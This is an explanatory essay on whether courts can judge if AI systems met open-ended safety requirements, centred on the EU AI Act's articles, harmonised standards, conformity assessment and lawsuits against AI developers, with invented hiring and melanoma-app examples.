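# Can courts decide whether an AI system met a technical safety standard?

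## What would a court have to decide?

Laws, contracts and technical standards for artificial intelligence (AI) often describe safety in general terms. (A technical standard is a document published by a standards body, an industry or a single company on how to build, test or manage something.) For example, the European Union's AI Act classes systems in sensitive fields such as hiring as "high-risk" and requires that people be able to oversee them "effectively" while they are in use. The Act attaches no number to "effectively". The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) expects the idea of effective oversight to influence English judges too. When a developer disagrees with a regulator, a customer or an injured person about whether a system met such a requirement, they may ask a court to decide.

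Such disputes have begun to reach the courts. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that it developed models without the "safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public" (California Attorney General, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*).

### Speed limits and reasonable care

Legislators can put a fixed number in a requirement or leave it to be judged case by case. Under a speed limit of 65 miles per hour, a driver doing 66 has broken the law, whatever the conditions. If the law instead requires reasonable care, someone has to decide afterwards whether the driver was careful enough given the rain, light and traffic. *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) uses nearly the same examples to distinguish what lawyers call "rules" from what they call "standards". Because technical standards are something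 different, "open-ended clause" is a less confusing name for a requirement with no fixed number.

Korobkin treats fixed rules and open-ended standards as ends of a spectrum, and a requirement can move along it over time. Suppose a law requires landlords to provide "habitable" apartments, and a court finds that an apartment without heating fails. Once later courts rely on that ruling, the open-ended requirement includes a fixed rule that apartments must have heating. "Adequate testing" of an AI system could acquire fixed rules in the same way, but only after a number of cases have reached judgment.

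A legislator might choose a vague standard over a fixed rule partly because of when the work has to be done. Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) describes the choice as one between giving a law its content before people act and doing so afterwards. A fixed rule is hard to write, since the drafters have to think through many situations in advance, but easy to apply, so it works well when the same dispute comes up often. Korobkin argues that standards do better where the facts vary a lot from case to case, or where the right answer changes with time. His example is a safety device that costs too much to be worth fitting one year and is well worth fitting the next. A rule that excuses manufacturers from fitting it is then wrong until it is amended, while a duty to take "cost-justified" precautions needs no amendment.

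AI fits that description about as well as any technology does. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend that lawmakers start with high-level principles for the most capable systems, such as a duty to make them "safe and secure", and move towards specific rules, such as a prescribed test protocol, as knowledge improves. They favour this approach because people understand the risks poorly, many safety practices are still new, and developers are best placed to improve them. They concede that principles give developers less certainty and cost more to enforce. They also assume that regulators are better at assessing whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. That may be true of a regulator with specialist staff, which is why they want governments to build up such staff urgently. A judge who sees one AI case in a career would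 probably be less able to make that assessment.

A vague standard also makes it harder for the developer to plan. Korobkin gives the example of a manufacturer who may dump a by-product in a landfill wherever that is "reasonable", and who therefore has to study the health risks, the neighbourhood and the alternatives to predict what a court would think. The court judges the decision later, when everybody knows what went wrong. Korobkin lists hindsight bias, the habit of seeing a past event as more predictable than it was, among the reasons why rules and open-ended clauses may work differently in practice.

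### Three questions in one dispute

In an invented case, a developer sells a supermarket chain a system that ranks job applications, and promises in the contract that it has tested the system adequately. Before the sale, the developer ran 4,000 old applications through the system and found that the rankings matched human recruiters' choices in 93% of cases. A year later, the chain notices that applicants with a gap in their work history almost never reach an interview. Hardly any of the test applications had such a gap. The chain calls the testing inadequate, and the developer replies that everyone in the trade tests this way.

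A judge would first have to interpret the promise, and no test result can settle what it means. The judge would have to decide whether "adequately" means testing as well as other developers do, or well enough to catch any serious fault that a careful person would have looked for. The judge would also have to decide whether the promise covers only the version that the chain bought or later updates as well.

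The court would also have to decide the facts: which tests the developer ran, on which version and with what results; whether anyone at the company had raised the issue of career gaps; and how the system treats two applications that are identical except for a gap. It can answer these questions from records and experiments, if the chain can obtain them.

The court would still have to judge whether, given that meaning and those facts, 4,000 applications with hardly any gaps were enough. The two sides could agree on every number and still disagree about this.

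The chain's claim rests on a contract, but a law could contain the same word and raise the same three questions. The EU AI Act's requirements for hiring systems do not apply until 2 December 2027, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), so an EU claim brought today would have to rely on a contract or an older law.

American judges already divide cases this way. In *U.S. Bank v. Village at Lakeridge* (2018), Justice Elena Kagan wrote for a unanimous Supreme Court that a bankruptcy judge had to tackle "three kinds of issues", which were purely legal, purely factual, and mixed. The factual issues cover "who did what, when or where, how or why". The mixed question is whether those facts satisfy the legal test. In that case, a retired surgeon had paid $5,000 for a $2.76 million claim against a bankrupt company after a company officer he was dating offered it to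 him. The courts had to decide whether the two had dealt with each other as strangers would.

Whether a question is one of law, fact or both affects how closely an appeal court reviews the trial court's answer. An appeal court decides legal questions afresh, but it leaves findings of fact alone unless they are clearly wrong. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS discusses standard of review for mixed questions of law and fact* (2018) quotes Kagan's explanation that appeal courts should typically decide a mixed question for themselves when it requires developing principles that will be useful in other cases. When a mixed question is closely tied to the details of one case, as the question about the surgeon's purchase was, the trial court's answer should usually stand.

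The hiring dispute could be treated as mainly factual or mainly legal. Counting career gaps in 4,000 applications is highly specific to this case. But the first court to decide what adequate testing of a ranking system requires would be setting guidance for everyone who tests one, so appeal courts will probably decide more in early cases than in later ones.

### Who finds the facts

In the United States, a jury often finds the facts when the plaintiff sues for money, and it usually also decides questions of judgment, such as whether a company took reasonable care. A judge decides whether to order a company to do something or to stop. English judges sit without a jury in nearly all civil cases, and the EU's courts have no juries.

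An expert witness is a specialist whom the court allows to give an opinion, while an ordinary witness mostly reports what he or she saw, heard or did. In the hiring case, a statistician could estimate the chance that a test on those 4,000 applications would miss the fault. Courts have their own rules about which experts they will hear, and the judge or jury still decides whether the testing was adequate. Taylor Wessing doubts that any single expert could cover a whole AI dispute, and suggests that judges may need tutorials in the basic science before hearing the evidence.

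### Five routes into court

In civil (non-criminal) cases, the party who sues normally carries the burden of proof, which means they lose if the evidence leaves a matter undecided. The claim only has to be more likely true than not, a test English lawyers call the balance of probabilities and American lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence. What this requires in practice depends on the legal route the case takes.

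A regulator or a state's attorney general can bring an enforcement action, as California did. Florida's attorney general had already sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), Florida wants penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, damages, an injunction (a court order to do something or to stop doing it) and disgorgement (handing over profits). Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that California also wants the company to change its practices and give up profits. Each state must prove a violation of the law it invokes, and that law need not mention testing or safeguards. Both states allege deception, among other things. A deception claim depends on what the company told people, so a state could win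 one without proving that the company's safety measures were inadequate.

The order is different in the EU, where the regulator decides first and the developer then goes to court. *Article 101* of the AI Act covers fines on companies that provide general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. The European Commission, the EU's executive, must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply before imposing a fine. The company can then appeal to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has to support its finding of a violation with evidence, and the company has to show where the decision was wrong. A developer appealing a refused certificate starts from a weaker position, because it had to convince a notified body (an outside organisation that an EU country has designated to check products) that its system met the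 requirements, and it failed. If it wins the appeal, it usually gets a fresh decision rather than a certificate from the judge. How closely a court re-examines decisions like these, known as the standard of review, can matter more than the burden of proof.

The person who suffered harm brings an injury claim, and the main remedy is money. To prove negligence, that person must show that the developer fell below the standard of care, the level of caution the law expects, and that this caused the harm. In *AI Tort Liability* (2026), MacKenzie, a retired American judge, argues that such claims may shape AI faster than legislation does, because plaintiffs are increasingly challenging AI systems' guardrails, warnings and monitoring, and judges are used to assessing engineering choices. Many claims never reach that assessment. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*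 (2026) reports that, in the cases it analysed, courts wanted some evidence before ordering a company to open its files, but the evidence was in those files.

The law can ease the claimant's burden of proof. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that American courts sometimes presume negligence when an accident is of a kind that ordinarily happens only through negligence, and the defendant must then prove that it took adequate care. But with a new kind of AI system, nobody may know what ordinarily causes accidents. The European Union's new law on defective products, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), goes further for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. According to the European Parliament's summary, the claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but can ask the court for access to relevant evidence that the manufacturer holds. Chambers'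 *Defective by Design* explains that if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court must then presume it unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. DataGuidance notes that claimants can show the difficulty is excessive without explaining how the AI system works. None of this would help a rejected job applicant much. The directive compensates personal injury, damage to property and loss of data, so the applicant would more likely turn to discrimination law.

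In a contract claim the customer sues the supplier, usually for damages, and the contract's wording can change what the customer has to prove. Taylor Wessing imagines a case in which a city council buys a system on the promise of "safe, intelligent traffic management" and the signals start changing erratically. If "safe" is an absolute guarantee, the council need only prove that the system was dangerous, but if it is a promise to use reasonable skill and care, the council must also prove that the supplier was careless. In either case, the supplier can point in its defence to the council's contractual duties to keep people supervising the system and to halt it after a serious incident. Taylor Wessing then imagines experts who estimate a 65% chance that the original training caused the accidents and a 35% chance that the council's own retraining did. A 65% chance is more likely than not, but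 English judges have been wary of treating a statistical estimate as proof of what happened in a particular case. The firm suspects that such estimates may be the only honest evidence available in AI disputes.

The last route is to sue for a court order that prevents harm, rather than for money. On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in a California state court to stop them from developing or deploying new AI models, according to Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on recent incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, and on the companies' own warnings about catastrophe. The nonprofits must prove that the companies are breaking California's law on unfair business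 practices and that only an order will prevent further violations. Legal interpretation is unusually important here because the judge must decide whether a general law on business practices covers the development of a risky technology before considering any evidence about safeguards.

### Two meanings of "justiciable"

Lawyers use the word "justiciable" in two senses. In the ordinary sense, which FindLaw's *Justiciable* takes from a legal dictionary, a matter is justiciable if a court can decide it according to legal principles. The narrow sense comes from Article III of the US Constitution, which limits federal courts to actual "cases and controversies". FindLaw's *Justiciability Doctrines* lists the four doctrines that follow from this limit: standing (the plaintiff has a real stake in the outcome), ripeness (the dispute is not premature), mootness (it is not already over) and the political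 question doctrine (the matter does not belong to the elected branches). Nolo's *Justiciable Definition* combines the two senses, as many lawyers do.

Whether courts can decide, in the ordinary sense, if an AI system was safe enough is a question about evidence and legal reasoning. It arises in London and Luxembourg as much as in Washington, and it is separate from whether the law allows a court to hear the case. Article III does not bind the state court that has the nonprofits' case, but California has its own limits on who may sue, and a judge could dismiss the suit on that ground without considering whether the companies' safeguards are adequate. The supermarket chain has a contract and a loss, so no court would refuse to hear its claim, but the court could still find that nobody can say how many applications with career gaps would have been enough.

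## What do AI safety laws and standards ask for, and where are they unclear?

The supermarket chain's contract depended on one open-ended word, "adequately". The main safety requirements in the EU AI Act depend on many such words. Article 9 (risk management), Article 14 (human oversight) and Article 15 (accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity) apply to high-risk systems. Article 55 applies to the most capable general-purpose models.

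### The wording of the four articles

Article 9 of the Act requires developers to reduce risks until what remains "is judged to be acceptable", but does not specify who makes that judgment. In practice the developer makes it first and, as the German engineering association VDE explains, may not put the system on the market if the remaining risk is unacceptable. A court would have to choose whether to review the developer's judgment for defensibility or make its own. The article also requires developers to eliminate or reduce risks as far as is "technically feasible", but it covers only risks that design or technical information can "reasonably" mitigate, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A developer could argue that the word "reasonably" excuses it from making a ruinously expensive fix, and the other side could reply that the fix was technically feasible.

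Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems "effectively", to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, the article requires at least two competent people to verify critical decisions, except in some policing and border cases. A court could easily count the people, but it would still have to decide whether they were competent.

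*Article 15* requires an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". It also requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, which could be much stricter, since a system can be robust enough for its job even if its developer could have made it more robust. Systems also "shall be resilient" against attackers' attempts to exploit their vulnerabilities, with no qualifier in that sentence. On a literal reading, one successful attack might prove a violation. A court would more likely read this requirement together with the next sentence of the article, which requires security measures "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks".

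The most useful part of Article 15 for a judge may be the duty to declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use. If the instructions declare 95% accuracy and the system achieves 88% under the same conditions, the court has a fixed number to apply, although the developer chose it.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to reduce what the Act calls systemic risks. A voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission has endorsed, is meant to help developers comply, but its Safety and Security chapter also has open-ended clauses. Under Commitment 8, signatories must describe in their safety frameworks who is responsible for managing risk, and must give those people "appropriate resources", which include staff, money, information and computing power. A regulator and a developer could easily disagree about how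 much computing power a team needs to evaluate a model properly. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a detailed checklist for allocating responsibilities but covers resources in less depth.

### Where the wording is unclear

Words of degree are the most obvious problem. Like "adequately" in the supermarket chain's contract, an "appropriate level" of robustness could mean the level that competitors reach or something stricter. The two can differ widely in a young industry where everyone tests too little.

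The law often does not name a measure either. Article 15 refers to "the relevant accuracy metrics" without listing any. In machine learning, accuracy usually means the share of predictions that are correct. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* that the Commission uses the word more broadly, to mean a system's capability to perform its intended task.

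Two parties may agree on the measure and still have no threshold. If a hiring system wrongly rejects 2% of good applicants, the phrase "judged to be acceptable" doesn't specify whether 2% is too many.

The conditions of use can be just as hard to define. Article 15 requires resilience to faults in "the environment in which the system operates". If a developer tested a camera system in daylight and it later failed in fog, the parties would argue about whether fog was part of that environment. The Act links performance to a system's intended purpose, which the developer describes, so the developer has some incentive to describe it narrowly.

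Finally, some requirements refer to the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which changes over time. A defence against malicious inputs may be the best available when a system goes on sale and out of date a few months later. Since Article 15 requires consistent performance throughout a system's life, a court may have to decide whether the developer should have updated the defence.

Checklists help to a limited extent. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) breaks the Act's requirements down into individual checks. The seven checks for human oversight cover procedures and safeguards, such as whether an operator can take control at any time. None tests how often people catch the system's mistakes. For robustness, five of the seven checks are tests, but one of those five requires only that somebody has deliberately attacked the system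 to find its weaknesses. A developer could pass it even if most of the attacks succeeded. The paper presents its list as one workable reading of the law and allows for others.

### One app, several verdicts

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues use the example of an app that checks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. One real app claims 99.8% accuracy, but because melanoma is rare, an app that labelled everyone healthy could score about as well.

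Suppose a developer tests two versions of such an app on 1,000 people, ten of whom have melanoma. The numbers below are invented, and the last column is for an app that tells everyone they don't have melanoma.

| | Version A | Version B | Always "healthy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found (out of 10) | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| False alarms (out of 990 healthy people) | 1 | 45 | 0 |
| Accuracy: share of all answers that are right | 99.3% | 95.4% | 99.0% |
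| Recall: share of melanomas found | 40% | 90% | 0% |
| Precision: share of alarms that are right | 80% | 17% | no alarms |

If an "appropriate level" means at least 99% accuracy, version A passes, and so does the app that never finds a melanoma. If it means at least 80% recall, only version B passes.

Combining the measures into one score does not remove the problem, because two commonly used scores rank the two versions differently. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 0.53 for version A and 0.28 for version B. Balanced accuracy, which averages the share of melanomas found and the share of healthy people cleared, is 70% for A and 93% for B.

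The disagreement comes from how each formula weighs the two kinds of error. Plain accuracy treats a missed melanoma and a false alarm as equally bad. If a missed melanoma is instead *U* times as bad as a false alarm, Version A's six missed melanomas and one false alarm add up to 6*U* + 1, and Version B's errors add up to *U* + 45. B is better when *U* is greater than 8.8.

A statistician can tell a court where that line falls, but deciding whether missing a cancer is more than about nine times as bad as sending a healthy person to a dermatologist requires a value judgment. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that using any such number assumes a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health system, an assumption some people would reject.

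Choosing the test data also requires judgment. Version B found nine of the ten melanomas, but with so few cases, the usual 95% confidence interval for its true recall runs from about 55% to nearly 100%, so a court that wanted 80% could not be sure that B had reached it. The developer must also decide which features of the population, such as sex, age and ethnicity, the test group should match. Matching all of them at once takes a very large dataset. If only one of the ten melanomas was on dark skin, the test provides almost no evidence of how well the app works for patients with dark skin.

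How well a dermatology app must perform depends on what it is for. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that an app that replaces dermatologists' check-ups should outperform dermatologists, while one that supplements visits to a family doctor might not need to be as good. Comparing an app with dermatologists also leaves open whether the benchmark is the average dermatologist or the best one.

They conclude that uniform thresholds cannot work for the Act's high-risk systems. That is convincing for the whole range of systems the Act covers, but less so for a single kind of product. For example, a technical standard for melanoma apps could set a minimum recall, and its drafters would then make the value judgment instead of the judge.

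The Act requires developers to document which metrics they used, why those metrics suit the system, and how accurate the system is for particular groups of people. A judge could therefore evaluate the developer's reasons, which is easier than choosing a metric independently. This is harder if the developer reports only a combined score, since that can hide which kind of error the system makes.

### The technical standards that should fill the gaps

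The Act relies on harmonised standards to supply the detail. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies that work together on AI, to write them in ten areas. Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows it has a presumption of conformity, so the authorities must show that it does not comply.

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first to get that far. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and that it became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that it sets requirements for AI providers' quality management systems in any sector. A quality management system is a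 set of procedures for planning, checking and recording work. Following EN 18286 is therefore evidence that a developer is well organised, but the system it sells could still fail in fog.

The standards that deal more directly with the disputed words were further from completion. The table combines the dates for EN 18286 with a July overview in Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026). For accuracy and robustness, it uses the status that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found in January. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft.

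| Subject | Document | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published; in the Official Journal since October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Public consultation until 30 July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Public consultation until 30 July 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Public consultation until 20 August 2026 |
| Bias; data quality | prEN 18283; prEN 18284 | With the Commission in July 2026; consultation due in September |
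| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 | Still in drafting in January 2026 |
| Human oversight | none listed separately | Requested by the Commission |

According to VDE, the risk management draft does set an order for safety measures, with safe design first, then protective measures, and only then information and training for users. If the final version keeps this order, a developer who relied on a warning label when it could have redesigned the product will have to justify that choice. The developer still has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

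The draft on accuracy and robustness should explain how to select, measure and validate metrics, and what to document. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to leave the hard choices to developers and ultimately to the enforcement agencies. They write that standards bodies usually avoid questions of value and that there is no scientific consensus on acceptable error rates across so many uses. If they are right, the published version will help a court decide whether a developer measured recall properly, but not whether 90% recall was high enough.

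When drafters do make such choices, it matters who they are and whose interests they consider. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness about how the AI standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### What a court could use before 2027 and 2028

In July 2026, the EU postponed parts of the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because neither the standards nor the national authorities were ready. Articles 9, 14 and 15 now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, including hiring systems, from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For high-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028.

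The Omnibus did not rewrite the open-ended clauses in those articles. But under it, a high-risk system counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirement if it satisfies certain conditions in the EU's separate law on the security of digital products.

Systems on the market before the new dates are exempt from the requirements unless their designs later undergo "significant changes", but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If a developer retrains a product every few months, the main dispute could be over what counts as "significant", because that determines whether Articles 9, 14 and 15 apply.

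Article 55 of the EU AI Act is already in force. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November 2026. Developers can rely on the Code of Practice to show compliance if the Commission has assessed it as adequate, but the Code brings no presumption of conformity. If a case about compliance reached a court, the judges would probably interpret an open-ended clause much as the Commission's report on Commitment 8 does, from the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and the purpose of the law. The report also considers proportionality and the principle that a law should have practical effect.

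For high-risk systems, a court hearing a contract or injury claim before the new dates could use existing technical documents as evidence of what careful developers do. For example, ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, an international report on testing AI systems, has called since 2020 for developers to justify their choice of metrics by the risks involved. A judge could ask whether the melanoma app's developer did this, and wouldn't need to rely on the AI Act to do so. The European drafts could also be used as evidence, though a judge would probably give them less weight because they may still change. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, is a poor guide to the Act's quality management requirement because, according to the Commission, its goals and definitions differ from the Act's.

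One open-ended clause about safeguards took effect on 2 December 2026. It concerns AI systems that can generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. If such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible, a developer may not put the system on the market, even if it has another purpose, unless it has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to "reliably prevent" that output. Under the Omnibus's introductory text, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and also demonstrably prevent the output or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. A developer therefore cannot win just by showing that its filter matches the state of the art. If the filter stops 995 of every 1,000 attempts, the court still has to decide whether that is a sufficient reduction.

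## Who checks an AI system before a court does, and how reliable are the checks?

In the EU, a developer's own staff will usually be the first to decide whether its high-risk AI system meets the AI Act. Before selling such a system, the developer must complete a conformity assessment. The Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's annotated copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines this as the process of demonstrating whether a system fulfils the requirements for high-risk systems, which include Articles 9, 14 and 15. Those requirements do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so evidence about how well the checks work must come from other products and from early compliance tools.

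### Who assesses which system

The route depends mainly on the system's purpose. The table is based on the European Commission's *Article 43*, which reproduces the Act's rules on conformity assessment, and on the changes the European Union made in July 2026.

| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Hiring, education and most other stand-alone high-risk uses | The developer |
| Biometric systems, if the developer has fully applied harmonised standards | The developer or a notified body, as the developer chooses |
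| Other biometric systems | A notified body |
| Biometric systems for police, immigration or asylum authorities | A public authority takes the notified body's place |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law names, often a notified body |

The supplier of the supermarket chain's ranking system would therefore do its own conformity assessment. The table leaves out general-purpose models because the Act requires these assessments only for high-risk systems.

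For biometric systems, the number of outside checks depends on how quickly the standards bodies finish their work. EN 18286 covers only quality management. If the other standards are not in place by December 2027, developers will have to have a notified body assess their systems. Once those standards are available, a developer that applies them in full can assess its own systems again.

Developers also make an earlier decision that can exempt a system from the procedure. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, explain that a system used in a sensitive field is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The developer decides whether its system qualifies for this exemption. The developer must register the system and, before the sale, write down its reasons, which the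 authorities can ask to see.

De Cooman (2025), in *La légitimité de la standardisation de l'équité par le Règlement (UE)*, traces the trust placed in developers' own assessments to a 2008 EU decision on product rules. The decision calls the manufacturer "best placed" to assess a product because it knows the design and the production process in detail. A public agency, by contrast, assesses medicines before they go on sale. De Cooman accepts the argument for manufacturers more readily for ordinary products than for fundamental rights, where a company that knows how its ranking system works is not necessarily a good judge of whether it discriminates.

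For AI in regulated products such as toys and medical devices, the Act borrows its assessment procedures from existing product laws. Such AI generally counts as high-risk only if the product's own law already requires an outside assessment. Jacobs and colleagues, who work for Germany's accreditation body, argue that this overlooks risks specific to AI, and they doubt that all the borrowed procedures are suitable for assessing it.

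The July 2026 amendments keep this arrangement and require the assessor to examine the developer's quality management system too. Notified bodies that already assess such products can start assessing them against the AI requirements under their existing status, if their original approval covered certain competence requirements. They must still apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

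### What the assessor examines, and what the certificate means

A developer that assesses itself checks its own quality management system and technical documentation against the Act. A notified body, which is independent of the developer, examines the same two things. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the developer's application must describe the procedures that keep its quality system "adequate and effective", so the notified body has to apply that open-ended standard before a judge does. The developer must also declare that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body, which stops it from trying several at once.

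Annex VII of the Act, which governs these outside assessments, allows a notified body to ask for more evidence, run its own tests if the developer's do not satisfy it and, as a last resort, examine the trained model. In a later court case, a certificate is much better evidence about the system if the assessor ran its own tests than if it only checked that the documents were in order.

If the notified body is satisfied, it issues a certificate. According to Baig and Kazmi's *Article 44*, the certificate lasts up to four years for stand-alone systems and five for AI in regulated products, and the notified body can extend it. Software can change every few months, so the Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". If a system keeps learning after it goes on sale, changes that the developer planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

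Whichever route it takes, the developer then signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark, which also appears on toys and kettles. No government agency has to approve the product first, and the Commission's own guide describes the mark as a key indicator of compliance but not proof of it (Gornet and Maxwell, 2024, *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*). Many buyers nonetheless take the mark for official approval.

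Outside assessors were slow to appear. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* reported that a week before the August 2025 deadline, most member states were behind schedule in naming the national authorities that enforce the Act. In 2026 BriefGlance's *EU's AI Watchdog* reported that DEKRA, a German testing company, had become the first body accredited to audit high-risk biometric systems. Accreditation confirms that a body is competent, but a member state still has to designate it before it can issue certificates under the Act.

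### How the presumption of conformity works

A developer that follows a harmonised standard gets no legal benefit until the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. The blogger adamleonsmith, in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance*, calls this one of the most widely misunderstood points in EU product law. Before publication, the standard may be excellent, but the standards bodies could in theory have adopted one that was "gibberish, blank, or plain wrong". After publication, a system that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements, but only those that the published reference covers.

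Suppose a company sells a system that matches faces at stadium entrances, and the system fails in poor light. Because EN 18286 has limited coverage, following it would not give the company a presumption that the system is robust.

Each harmonised standard has an annex that matches its clauses to articles of the law, and consultants appointed by the Commission check the match. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, warn that a vague match weakens the presumption and makes litigation more likely. If the annex cited only "Article 15", for example, the stadium company could claim that the presumption covered resilience to deliberate attack, and an opponent could reply that the standard deals only with accuracy.

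Gornet and Maxwell say the presumption reverses the burden of proof. A developer that follows another route has to prove that its system meets the law, which they consider so commercially risky that few companies would try it. Bisconti and Galisai more cautiously say that the presumption shifts the burden of producing evidence, but the developer must still comply. Their version fits better with the fact that an opponent can rebut the presumption with evidence.

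The opponent could start by showing that the company did not follow the harmonised standard, perhaps because it skipped a test or tested an older version of the system. It could also argue that the published reference does not cover the requirement in dispute. The hardest case to bring is against a company that followed every clause and still sells a system that fails. The opponent then needs evidence of the failures, such as records of wrong matches at the stadium or a new experiment in poor light, and must persuade the authority or court that the failures violate the Act.

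The opponent needs the standard's text to do any of this, and standards bodies usually charge for it. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the Commission had to disclose four harmonised standards to two nonprofits, partly because people may need such documents to check whether a product complies with the law.

A developer can still support its case with international or company standards that are not referenced in the Official Journal, but it has to explain in its own documentation how following them satisfies the Act.

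### When a notified body refuses a certificate

Suppose a notified body refuses to certify the stadium system because the company tested it mostly in daylight, but the company believes its tests were enough. The Act requires an appeal procedure against notified bodies' decisions (European Commission, *Article 44*). It does not specify who hears the appeal, how long it may take or whether the reviewer may repeat the assessment.

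If the appeal fails, the company's next step depends on national law. Most notified bodies are private companies that developers pay under a contract. A national court may therefore have to decide whether the refusal was an official act or part of a contract dispute between two businesses before it considers whether daylight tests can show an "appropriate level" of robustness.

Few developers are likely to take the dispute to court. A developer cannot sell the system without the certificate, and testing it again at night would probably take weeks, while a lawsuit could take years. It can also revise its application and choose another notified body. Notified bodies may therefore decide what counts as enough testing in many cases that never reach court.

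If a notified body finds that a certified AI system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the developer fixes the problem by a deadline the body sets. The body must take proportionality into account and give reasons for its decision. A court would naturally start with those reasons, because they show which requirement the body thought the system had failed and on what evidence.

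Under the July 2026 amendments, the Commission's AI Office is responsible for any outside assessment required for a system that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model. The office delegates the work to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf. A company challenging a refusal might then have to go to the EU's courts in Luxembourg instead of a national court.

### When an authority finds a problem after the sale

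Once a system is on sale, national market surveillance authorities can investigate it. De Cooman notes that under Article 79 an authority needs "sufficient reasons" to consider that a system presents a risk before evaluating it. This is a weakness in a scheme that relies on self-assessment, because if a developer wrongly declares its system compliant and nobody complains, the authority may never have a reason to look.

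If the authority evaluates the system and finds a violation, it orders the developer to correct, withdraw or recall the system. If the developer does not act, the authority can restrict the system in its own country, and it tells the Commission and the other member states. If one of them objects, the Commission decides under Article 81 whether the national measure was justified. The developer can challenge the national order in that country's courts, but a challenge to the Commission's decision goes to the EU's courts. National and EU courts could therefore both hear the same disagreement about robustness.

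Article 80 gives authorities a similar procedure for a system that its developer wrongly classed as not high-risk. Article 82 covers a system that meets the Act's requirements but still presents a risk. The authority can require the developer to deal with that risk, so a developer that shows its system complies may still have to change it.

The AI Office now does most of the checking of systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models. It can open an investigation when it has reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, order a company to preserve relevant data and provide access to the system, and appoint outside experts. Before it decides against a company, it must send the company its preliminary findings and let it see the file, except for confidential and internal documents. National judges have only a small part. If national law requires a warrant for an inspection, the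 judge checks that the inspection is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not review whether the investigation is necessary.

Many of these cases could end without a ruling on what the Act requires. A company under investigation can offer commitments, such as more testing or a new safeguard, and the AI Office can make them binding and close the case. The system may become safer, but other developers do not learn whether the original testing was adequate.

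### Do assessors agree with each other?

Technical standards are based on the assumption that independent laboratories will get similar results from the same test. Bisconti and Galisai explain that this is difficult with AI because the same model can give different outputs to the same input, and small changes in the test data can cause large drops in performance. Engineers can often remove the variation in outputs in a laboratory, but the system may then behave differently from the one customers use.

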